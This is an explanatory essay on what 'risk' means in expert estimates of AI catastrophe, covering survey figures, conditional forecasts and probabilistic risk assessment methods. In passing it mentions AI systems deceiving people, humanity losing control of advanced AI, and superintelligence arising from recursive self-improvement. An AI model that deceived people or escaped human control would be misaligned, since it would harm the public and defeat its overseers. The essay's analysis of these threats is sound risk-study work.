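# What experts mean by risk when they assess AI catastrophe, and which meanings regulators can use

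## The words experts use: risk, probability, uncertainty and harm

In everyday speech, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. The word also has several technical meanings in risk analysis, the field that estimates and compares dangers such as reactor accidents and toxic chemicals. People who study advanced AI use it for harms ranging from faulty medical advice to human extinction, and their estimates of risk differ widely, partly because they disagree about what AI will do and partly because they mean different things by the word.

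Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that he also considered the risk from current AI models low. Whether the two statements are consistent depends on what each refers to, and most of the terms for working that out are older than the AI debate.

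### Five technical senses of "risk"

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, sorted the common technical uses of the word into five and illustrated them all with smoking. AI supplies examples just as easily:

1. **An unwanted event that may or may not occur.** "Losing control of an AI system is one of the risks of building it."
2. **The cause of such an event.** "AI that improves itself is the biggest risk in the field."
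3. **The probability of such an event.** "The risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years is 10%."
4. **The expected value of such an event, meaning its probability times its severity.** "A cyberattack with a 2% chance of happening, which would kill 500 people, carries a risk of 10 deaths."
5. **The fact that someone decides with known probabilities.** "A bank that knows from millions of past cases how often its fraud detector errs is deciding under risk."

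Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* lists the last two senses in the opposite order, so naming the senses is safer than numbering them.

The event and cause senses of "risk" do not include a number. Someone who says that extinction is "a risk of AI" in the event sense has said only that it could happen, whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion.

Risk can be measured as a probability or as an expected value, and the two measures can rank the same two dangers in opposite orders. Suppose one kind of AI accident has a 10% chance of occurring and would kill 10 people, while another has a 0.1% chance and would kill a million. The first is a hundred times as likely, so it is the greater risk by probability. But its expected death toll is one, compared with 1,000 for the second, which makes the second the greater risk by expected value. When several outcomes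 are possible, the analyst calculates the expected harm by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results.

Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the practice of calling them "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential assessment of nuclear power. Expected value is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. Linguistic evidence suggests that the technical definitions have had almost no effect on everyday speech, so a legislator who hears an engineer call a risk "small" will probably not think of probability multiplied by severity.

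Unlike the other senses of risk, the known-probabilities sense describes a type of decision and doesn't measure anything. Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, point out that on a strict reading, a decision either is made under risk or isn't, so it makes no sense to ask which of two such decisions is riskier. They add that economists, who adopted this usage in the 1950s, have not kept to it very strictly.

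### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

Three of the five senses depend on probability, and that word has more than one meaning too.

On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion within some group of cases, the reference class. The probability that a man over 60 has diabetes is the share of men over 60 who have it. If an AI coding agent deletes files it should have left alone in 30 out of 10,000 test runs, the frequency is 0.3%. Anyone who doubts that figure can rerun the tests and count again.

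The frequency view has two well-known difficulties. The first is choosing the reference class. A single run of the coding agent belongs to the class of all its runs, but also to the class of long runs and the class of runs on a live database, and the proportion of deletions may differ in each. The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that any event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The second difficulty is the event that happens only once, such as human extinction, for which there are no past cases to count. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that a probability for a single case has no meaning of its own, only one derived from a series of similar cases. Placani and Broadhead note that frequency theorists have no agreed solution to either problem.

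The other view takes a probability to be a degree of belief, a number between zero and one that measures how confident a particular person is. If Jane's degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow is one third, her degree of belief that it will stay dry must be two thirds. This view works for one-off events such as human extinction, and the probabilities people give for extinction are degrees of belief. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Hubinger's figure as a personal estimate that is not a measurement and does not commit anyone else at his company.

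A drawback of this view is that each person may have a different probability for the same event, so strictly speaking one should say whose probability is meant, and it isn't obvious how to prefer one to another. Most defenders of the view therefore require a person's beliefs to respect the evidence and obey the rules of probability. One of these rules is that a specific route to an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself.

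Groups of experts do not always pass that last test. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer to a narrower question, about humanity losing control of advanced AI, was higher, at 10%. Because each figure summarises many people's answers, no individual need have contradicted themselves, but it would be a mistake to treat either figure as precise.

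Many expert judgements fall between the two views. An engineer who guesses, before any test, how often a new agent will delete files states a degree of belief about a frequency. Test runs can later show that the guess was wrong, but nobody can check an extinction estimate against observed frequencies in this way.

### Uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by their source. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that remains even when people understand the process well, as with throws of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more knowledge could in principle reduce it. Someone throwing a die that has been loaded in an unknown way faces both kinds. A few hundred throws will remove much of the epistemic uncertainty by showing how often each number comes up, but they won't reduce the aleatory uncertainty about the next throw.

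AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, and repeated testing will show how often. It is also uncertain whether a model that behaved well in the laboratory would still behave well in charge of a power grid, but that is because nobody yet knows enough about how such models work.

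A degree of belief can reflect both chance and lack of knowledge, and readers can't tell from the number how much of each it contains. Someone who says "10%" might understand the process and think it goes wrong one time in ten, or might hardly understand it and feel unable to justify a lower number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found the second use common inside AI laboratories, where a 10% "p(doom)" (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders tend to take it for a failure rate like those safety engineers quote.

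The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He was trying to explain why businesses make profits. Suppose that one warehouse in a thousand burns down each year and that each is worth $1 million. Nobody knows which will burn, but an insurer of 10,000 warehouses can expect about ten fires a year and can cover the losses by charging each owner about $1,000. For the owners, the danger of fire becomes a fixed cost, like rent. Knight argued that if all business hazards were like this, there would be no profit. He thought profit exists because many business decisions are too unusual to group with others, so no one can work out the odds.

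"Knightian uncertainty" therefore refers to a situation in which no well-founded probabilities are available. The future of advanced AI seems to fit, since there is no pool of other civilisations over which to spread the loss. But Knight also wrote that a person who faces just one case will still put a number on their confidence and treat it like any other odds, and that whether the uncertainty was measurable makes no difference to how that person acts. Researchers do much the same when they give a percentage for extinction.

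Decision theorists inherited the distinction. They speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known (between 10% and 40%, say). Hansson argues that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. Only textbook dice and coins have probabilities that are known for certain, so a person who treats a real problem as a decision under risk is simplifying it. This holds even when experts supply exact figures, because experts have been wrong before, and for non-experts the chance that they are wrong again may be a large part of the danger. Strict Bayesians see no need for a separate category, because they hold that a rational person always has some degree of belief in every possible outcome, so that even Knight's uncertainty can be expressed as a probability.

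Ordinary English distinguishes risk from uncertainty differently from Knight and the decision theorists. Someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because grass snakes aren't poisonous. In this usage, uncertainty is a state of mind, while risk depends at least partly on facts about the world.

### Harm

Any sense of "risk" that quantifies expected harm needs a measure of severity. The usual measure is the number of deaths, which works better for some harms than for others. Philosophers often define harm as a setback to someone's interests, but critics reply that this explains one unclear notion by another. Losing two arms is clearly worse than losing one, but Placani and Broadhead ask how many headaches equal a severed spine, and how to count the extinction of a species. Health economists have units that combine length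 and quality of life, but these are controversial even for the ordinary illnesses they were designed for.

A more basic problem in the AI debate is that people name different harms. Among the well-known odds that Axios listed together, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things could go really badly without human extinction, so Amodei's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he is more worried. "Catastrophe" means harm above a stated size, but that size varies across studies and laws. "Existential risk" is narrower and covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a world in which everyone survives under a permanent tyranny could count.

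### Concepts, conceptions and definitions

Because "risk" has so many meanings, experts who disagree about AI risk sometimes, but not always, only need to define their terms. Thompson and Dean offer a way to tell when this is the case, starting with the ambiguous sentence "The peasants are revolting."

One listener takes "The peasants are revolting" as news of an uprising and another as a rude remark about the peasants. They have attached different *concepts* to the word "revolting". Two social scientists who study uprisings can share a concept of revolt but use different *definitions*, which are formulas or procedures laid down for a particular use. One counts only armed resistance as a revolt, and the other also counts rent strikes. If the first finds 12 revolts in a century and the second finds 40, both can be right, and they will see this as soon as each explains the counting rule.

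But the two may have reasons for their rules. One may believe that the study of revolt is really about power, and that leaving out the rent strikes misses most of what happened. Then they will still disagree after explaining their rules. Thompson and Dean call this a dispute between *conceptions*, worked-out views of what is essential to a concept. They take the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who observed that people can share the concept of justice and still disagree deeply about what justice requires.

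The same thing happens with AI. Imagine that Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%, but Ana counts any event that kills at least a thousand people, while Ben starts at a million. Each can give an estimate using the other's threshold. If their estimates match at the same threshold, they never disagreed; otherwise, they disagree about what AI is likely to do, and evidence bears on that question. This works because Ana and Ben already agree that risk depends on how likely and how large a harm is, and only need to specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

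Carla thinks that the risk is high for another reason: a few companies are imposing the technology on everyone else without asking. Ana suggests calling her own quantity "risk A" and Carla's "risk C". Carla can accept the labels and still object that an assessment of risk A leaves out what makes AI risky. Ana will answer that consent affects whether people should put up with a risk, not how big it is. They disagree about what a good definition of risk would have to include, so neither can settle the matter by stipulating one. Thompson and Dean conclude that stipulated definitions are generally useful only among people who already share a conception of risk.

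At the start, Ana and Ben were talking past each other in the strict sense. Two people do this when their statements seem to conflict only because they attach different concepts or definitions to the same word, so that both statements could be true. The conflict disappears once each says what the word stands for. Ana and Carla may also begin by talking past each other, but they still disagree after explaining what they mean.

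### Three families of conceptions

The *probabilist* conception holds that risk consists of the probability of unwanted events and the size of their consequences. Thompson and Dean's main example is a 1980 paper by Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, who had nuclear power in mind. Starr and Whipple recognised disagreement only about how likely the outcomes are and how much they matter.

The *knowledge-based* conception holds that risk is uncertainty about consequences, and that a probability describes this uncertainty only when combined with the knowledge behind it. On this view, a 10% estimate based on thousands of test runs describes a different situation from a 10% estimate based on a hunch. Analysts who take this view report each estimate with its strength of knowledge, a judgement of whether the data, assumptions and understanding behind it are strong, moderate or weak.

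The third family of conceptions ties risk to its social setting. On the *contextualist* conception, no single attribute is essential to risk, not even probability, and whether likelihood, consent, familiarity or control matters most depends on the setting. Proponents of the *social construction of risk* hold that what counts as a risk, and how people measure it, depends on social values, institutions and power. The sociologist Ulrich Beck, for instance, treated risk as a modern society's way of dealing with dangers produced by modernization. Thompson and Dean expect many social constructionists to be contextualists too, but they distinguish the two positions because a contextualist can accept that some hazards exist regardless of what anyone believes about them.

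## How to find out what a stated risk figure refers to

Whichever of these conceptions a reader favours, they can't accept or criticise a published figure until they know what it is a figure for. Six questions usually bring this out:

1. **What event?** People use "AI risk" for human extinction, for a cyberattack that closes hospitals and for a wrong answer to a single patient.
2. **How severe?** Extinction has its severity built in. "Catastrophe" doesn't, so it needs a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.
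3. **By when?** A 10% chance by 2030 is far more urgent than a 10% chance by 2100.
4. **Conditional on what?** Forecasters often assume something first, for instance that AI will progress quickly or that governments will pass no new rules.
5. **Posed by what?** The source of the danger may be one model, everything one company makes, or the whole course of AI development, including systems that nobody has built yet.
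6. **Whose probability?** It may belong to one person or summarise a group. If it summarises a group, it matters who joined and how the researchers combined the answers.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defines "x-risk" as extinction caused by AI, not extinction in general, before he discusses its probability. He uses "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of that event. He then writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, but readers have to work out what the 0.1% refers to. The estimate is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the number is 820,000.

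### How the choice of event changes the probability

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the same danger can look probable or improbable depending on which event the analyst chooses. It first gives the example of a "40% chance of rain", which may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days, or that the forecaster expects rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. With AI, the event could be that one particular interaction causes harm, or that at least one interaction does so during the year.

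Gasiola and colleagues give no numbers for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm in any single conversation, and people hold a billion conversations with it each year. If harm in one conversation doesn't change the chance of harm in another, the probability that all of them pass without serious harm is 1 − 1/1,000,000,000 raised to the power of a billion, or about 37%. The probability of at least one serious harm during the year is therefore about 63%.

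The company could advertise the one-in-a-billion figure while a critic published the 63%, and they wouldn't even be disagreeing. If use grew to ten billion conversations a year, the company's figure would stay the same and the critic's would rise to 99.995%. One quantity doesn't depend on the choice of event, and that is the expected number of harms, which is one a year at the original level of use. (The yearly probability is 63% and not 100% because some years bring two or more harms and others bring none.)

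The calculation depends heavily on conversations being independent, but a chatbot's conversations are not fully so, because they all run on the same model. A flaw that lets one harmful request through may let through many similar ones. Suppose that harms still average one a year but come in batches of a hundred. A batch then arrives about once a century, and the chance of any harm in a given year falls to about 1%. Anyone who sees only the 1% will think this chatbot much safer than one whose harms occur independently, though both cause the same number of harms on average.

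Small harms can build up in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. They worry about "risk hacking", in which companies left to assess their own products choose whichever interpretation of risk gives the lowest number. For example, a company that treats probability as observed frequency has a reason to collect little data, since a harm it has never recorded gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under more than one interpretation. For the chatbot, a regulator could ask for the chance of harm per conversation, the chance per year and the number of conversations.

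### An expert panel on catastrophe within five years

Some of the most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

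For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert might put 20 points on minor harm, 50 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts put on the catastrophic level.

The catastrophic level covered any of three very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Treating the first two as equally bad implies a value of $100,000 per death, far less than governments use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest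 to quantify. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

The figures are also conditional. They assume "business as usual", in which companies and governments keep up their existing practices but add no further safeguards against AI risks. The experts also answered for a world with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, and gave lower probabilities for all 24 risks:

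| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Neither column is a forecast of what will happen, because that also depends on which safeguards people adopt. The description of the safeguards was brief, so experts may have imagined different policies.

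No row of the table refers to a particular model or company. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons development, hacking and several other abilities of AI systems in general. "Competitive dynamics" refers to the pressure on companies and states to release systems before they are safe. The two causes act at different stages, and one disaster could involve both.

The probabilities come from experts who rated only risks in their own areas, with between 34 and 163 experts rating each risk. Some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments were only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as killing at least about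 800 million people. Some of the gap must come from this threshold and some from the choice of people, but the published numbers don't show how much comes from each.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many established frameworks for managing risk. This is convincing if the experts were thinking of a million deaths, but less so if many of them were thinking of $100 billion in fraud. We can't tell which they had in mind from an average across all kinds of harm.

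### Surveys about extinction

In the best-known surveys, AI researchers are asked about something much worse than a million deaths. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. One question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

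Both numbers correctly summarize the same answers. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median describes the typical researcher, and the mean gives more weight to the few who are very worried. Both numbers also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so neither is a probability of extinction alone.

The question had no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the mean was 14.4% when the survey team asked about the next 100 years. Another question was conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that 38% of respondents to that question gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. *Will Humanity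 Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who gave at least 10% to something as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. A campaigner who says "half of AI researchers" and a sceptic who says "little more than a third" can therefore both cite the same survey.

A shorter deadline should lower the estimate, and in this survey it did. In the 2022 survey that Nolan cited, the narrower question, about losing control of AI, got an answer five percentage points higher than the broader one, which is harder to defend. A plausible explanation is that people find a disaster easier to imagine once someone has told them how it would happen. A five-point difference between two surveys may mean nothing if their questions were different.

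Researchers still use the 2023 question as a benchmark, which lets them keep the wording nearly constant while changing who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of it to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference from the 2023 result mainly to who chose to attend, but also to more than two years of AI progress and to changes in the question, which added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) takes its title from the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers, which were asked the original question in November 2026. It is hard to say whose probability that is, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about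 these surveys. Their answers are therefore not obviously independent evidence.

Lists of famous people's estimates need the same care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives figures for eleven people, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe. Different definitions could explain a small gap, like the one between Hinton and Amodei, but could hardly explain the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun, who must disagree about what AI will do.

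### One panel with answers from 0.08% to 62%

Keeping the same panel and varying everything else shows most clearly how much the questions matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this with a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. It also asked about a catastrophe in which AI caused more than a tenth of the people alive to die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. For that event, the median expert's answers depended on the deadline and on how fast AI had progressed by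 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' highest answer is nearly 800 times their lowest because the questions specify different deadlines, speeds of progress and event sizes. In the rapid scenario, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the probability by ten. With the deadline at 2050, switching from slow to rapid progress multiplies it by five. The size of the event has the largest effect. The smaller event has the same $100 billion financial threshold as the Delphi study, but its death threshold is 20,000 times lower, so the two studies' results are not comparable.

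To turn the scenario figures into an ordinary forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios and rapid progress had a 30% chance, the probability of the larger catastrophe by 2050 would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. Someone who thought rapid progress almost certain would get close to 5% from the same table.

### Hubinger's two statements

Hubinger's 10% estimate for extinction is consistent with his low risk rating for current models because the two cover different periods and different AI systems. City AM reported that he was concerned about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI far more capable than people that emerges when AI systems build better ones.

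The 10% therefore covers everything AI development might produce by 2036, and most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. The low rating covers the models that existed when he wrote. A person can consistently believe both. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction was 0.01% in each of the next four years and 2% in each of the six years after that. The chance over the decade would be about 11%, even though the chance in the first year was tiny.

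It is also unclear what counts as a risk *from* current models. If today's models help to design their successors, and a successor causes a disaster, today's models contributed to it. Hubinger's low rating makes most sense as a judgement about the harm that current models might do directly. Someone who shared all his expectations but also counted the part current models play in building later systems could rate current models as riskier.

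His colleagues' statements differed subtly from his. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's remarks, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at the company, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. Neither gave a probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarised all three as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which matches Coxon's statement but ends about six years before Hubinger's deadline.

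### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Two experts can agree on the event, the deadline and the source of the danger and still talk past each other, because each has assessed a different part of the risk. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a way of separating the parts from research on natural disasters:

- **Hazard** is the source of the potential harm, including how powerful it is and often how likely it is to occur. For a volcano, it is the eruption.
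- **Exposure** is what the hazard could harm, such as the people and buildings near the volcano.
- **Vulnerability** is how susceptible those people and buildings are. A town with shelters and an evacuation plan is less vulnerable than one without.

A risk exists only when hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present, so an eruption on an empty island endangers nobody. Zanotti and colleagues use this breakdown to find out where people can intervene, not to replace the definition of risk as probability and severity. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing permission to build near it, or reduce vulnerability by paying for shelters. People can sometimes remove a technological hazard itself, as several countries did when they banned asbestos. In computing, age limits on social networks reduce exposure, while antivirus software and spam filters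 reduce vulnerability.

They also observe that a minimal hazard can carry a high risk if exposure is high enough. For example, each of the chatbot's billion conversations a year is almost harmless, and the danger comes from how many there are.

Suppose a health ministry asks two experts whether a new AI model endangers hospitals. Dana tests the model and reports that the risk is high, because it breaks into a typical hospital network in 80% of attempts. Erik inspects the hospitals and reports that the risk is low, because with their good backups and well-trained staff, only 1% of break-ins would interrupt patient care.

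Both may be right, because Dana has assessed the hazard and Erik the vulnerability. The ministry needs both results as well as the exposure. If criminals use the model against 500 hospitals a year, they will break into 400 and interrupt care at four. If the hospitals were so badly prepared that 30% of break-ins interrupted care, the number would be 120, though Dana's test results would be the same.

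Multiplying the parts like this is a simplification. Criminals may target the hospitals with the weakest defences, and a model that is good at breaking in may also be good at destroying backups. If so, Erik's 1% is too low for this model. If Erik rejects that suggestion, he and Dana have a real disagreement, which they can investigate by testing the model against a hospital's backups.

Researchers divide risk in different ways. The experts in the Delphi study also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability in that study as a combination of exposure, meaning how much a group interacts with AI or depends on it, and sensitivity, meaning how badly the hazard would harm it. Zanotti and colleagues use the word to mean something close to sensitivity alone. The experts judged finance to be one of the most vulnerable industries. That could be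 because banks use so much AI, because their defences against it are poor, or both, and a bank that wanted to become safer would need to know which.

### Common misreadings and how to spot them

Averaging several people's probabilities is reasonable only when they are for the same event, with the same deadline and the same conditions. A reader can test an average by trying to finish the sentence "There is a 26% chance that ...". That figure is roughly the average of the Forecasting Research Institute's 62%, the AI Impacts median of 5% and Hubinger's 10%, and the sentence can't be finished because the three figures refer to three different events.

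A combined probability for a list of risks is suspect if the researchers didn't report it themselves. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and the risks are probably correlated, since a single AI-assisted attack could belong under several headings. If the headings overlapped completely, the combined probability would be no higher than that of the most likely risk on the list.

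People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave "50% odds" that a major AI-driven harm event would happen by 2035, but that answer assumed that such an event would happen at some point. If "at some point" means by 2050, which has a 62% chance, the unconditional probability of an event by 2035 is half of 62%, or about 31%. Words such as "if", "given" and "conditional on" in the original indicate a condition, as do named scenarios such as "business as usual".

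Converting an estimate to a different deadline can also introduce errors. A 10% chance over ten years does not become 20% over 20 years, since the same method would give 110% over 110 years. If the chance were the same every year, 10% over a decade would correspond to about 1.05% a year and 19% over two decades. This conversion doesn't suit an estimate like Hubinger's, because he expects the danger to come from future systems and so has no reason to think every year equally dangerous.

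Finally, readers may mistake a change in the question for a change in opinion. The median AI researcher said 5% in 2023, and more than two years later the average member of the Harvard audience said about 50%. Different people had answered a slightly different question, so the gap doesn't show that people had become ten times as worried. To detect a change of mind, researchers have to ask the same kind of people the same question twice, which is why the Harvard team surveyed its audience both before and after the event.

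## How to estimate risk as probability and consequence

The probabilist conception of risk has the most developed estimation methods, because engineers have spent half a century using it to judge reactors and aircraft. Several recent papers on AI risk start from the form that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave it in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*.

### A list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick think that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions:

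1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Risk can be defined as the whole list of "triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) adds that the list should contain at least all the important scenarios, and that an analyst should begin by writing down what happens when everything goes to plan.

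Here is a list of scenarios for an imaginary AI model. The numbers are made up, and at most one scenario can happen in any year.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software fails | 10% | 10 | 11.001% |
| Attack on a power grid | 1% | 1,000 | 1.001% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.001% | 10 million | 0.001% |

The analyst fills in the last column by adding up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting that column against the number of deaths gives a "risk curve". The curve never rises from left to right, because every disaster that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least ten.

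The expected harm is (0.1 × 10) + (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.00001 × 10,000,000), or 111 deaths a year. About 90% of that comes from the pandemic, which almost certainly won't happen in any given year. No year will have 111 deaths, because the number will be zero, ten, 1,000 or ten million.

### Why one number loses information

People often define risk as probability *times* consequence. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading and prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Suppose one AI system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing one that kills 10 million. Multiplying gives both an expected harm of 100 deaths.

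If companies released a hundred systems of the first kind, there would be about ten accidents. Engineers could learn from them, and anyone who had put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would soon see that the estimate was too low. A hundred systems of the second kind would probably cause no accidents, so a badly wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades, until the first accident killed more people than live in Austria.

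The risk curves show this difference. The first system's curve starts at 10% and drops to zero after 1,000 deaths, while the second's stays at 0.001% up to 10 million. Because the curves cross, neither risk is larger at every death toll. An analyst can still reduce each curve to a single number by deciding how much worse one huge disaster is than many small ones, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information. They would rather show the decision-maker both curves and the difference in cost. They also argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since people accept risks only for the benefits that come with them.

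A list of triplets can also record different kinds of damage separately. One such table, for trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. A similar table for AI could have deaths along one side and dollars lost along the other, which would avoid the Delphi study's problem of mixing the two.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

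Engineers produce such lists by a procedure called probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear reactor, it goes roughly like this:

1. **Describe normal operation and choose the harm.** Pumps push water through the reactor to keep the fuel cool. The harm is a large release of radioactivity.
2. **List the events that could start an accident.** A pipe might burst, for example.
3. **Follow each event forwards with an event tree.** The tree branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. After the pipe bursts, the emergency cooling may fail and let the fuel melt, and then the containment building may leak.
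4. **Trace each failure backwards with a fault tree.** The emergency cooling fails if the power goes out or if both of its pumps break.
5. **Put a number on each branch.** The numbers come from records of past failures where these exist and from expert judgement where they don't.
6. **Combine the numbers.** The analyst multiplies along each path and adds up the paths that end in the same harm.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or the power is cut. Each pump has a 5% chance of failing, so if the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Adding the 0.75% chance of a power cut gives about a 1% chance that the cooling fails. If the containment then leaks in one case out of ten, the frequency of a large release by this path is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or once in a million years.

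The 0.25% is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If one in five pump failures has a cause that would disable both pumps, such as a flood, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, four times as high. Analysts who overlook shared causes can make a plant look much safer than it is.

The analyst is also unsure of the inputs. Kaplan and Garrick deal with this by stating a degree of belief about a frequency, here how often releases would happen if the plant could run for millions of years. This produces a family of risk curves, which lets the analyst say, for instance, "I am 90% confident that large releases happen less than once in 100,000 years." The frequency describes the aleatory uncertainty, and the spread of the curves describes the epistemic uncertainty.

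### Why numerical limits work for reactors and aircraft

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied these methods to American nuclear power and published risk curves for accidents. Critics objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any written list is incomplete and the worst danger may be one nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reply that it applies equally to whatever people would build instead of reactors. They suggest adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none of them has happened yet.

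If unlisted accidents happened on average three times in 1,000 years of reactor operation, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. So 1,000 years of operation without one is good evidence that they are rarer than that, but it can't show that they happen only once in a million years.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's methods but concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves is partly an answer to this criticism, since it includes the margin of error in the result.

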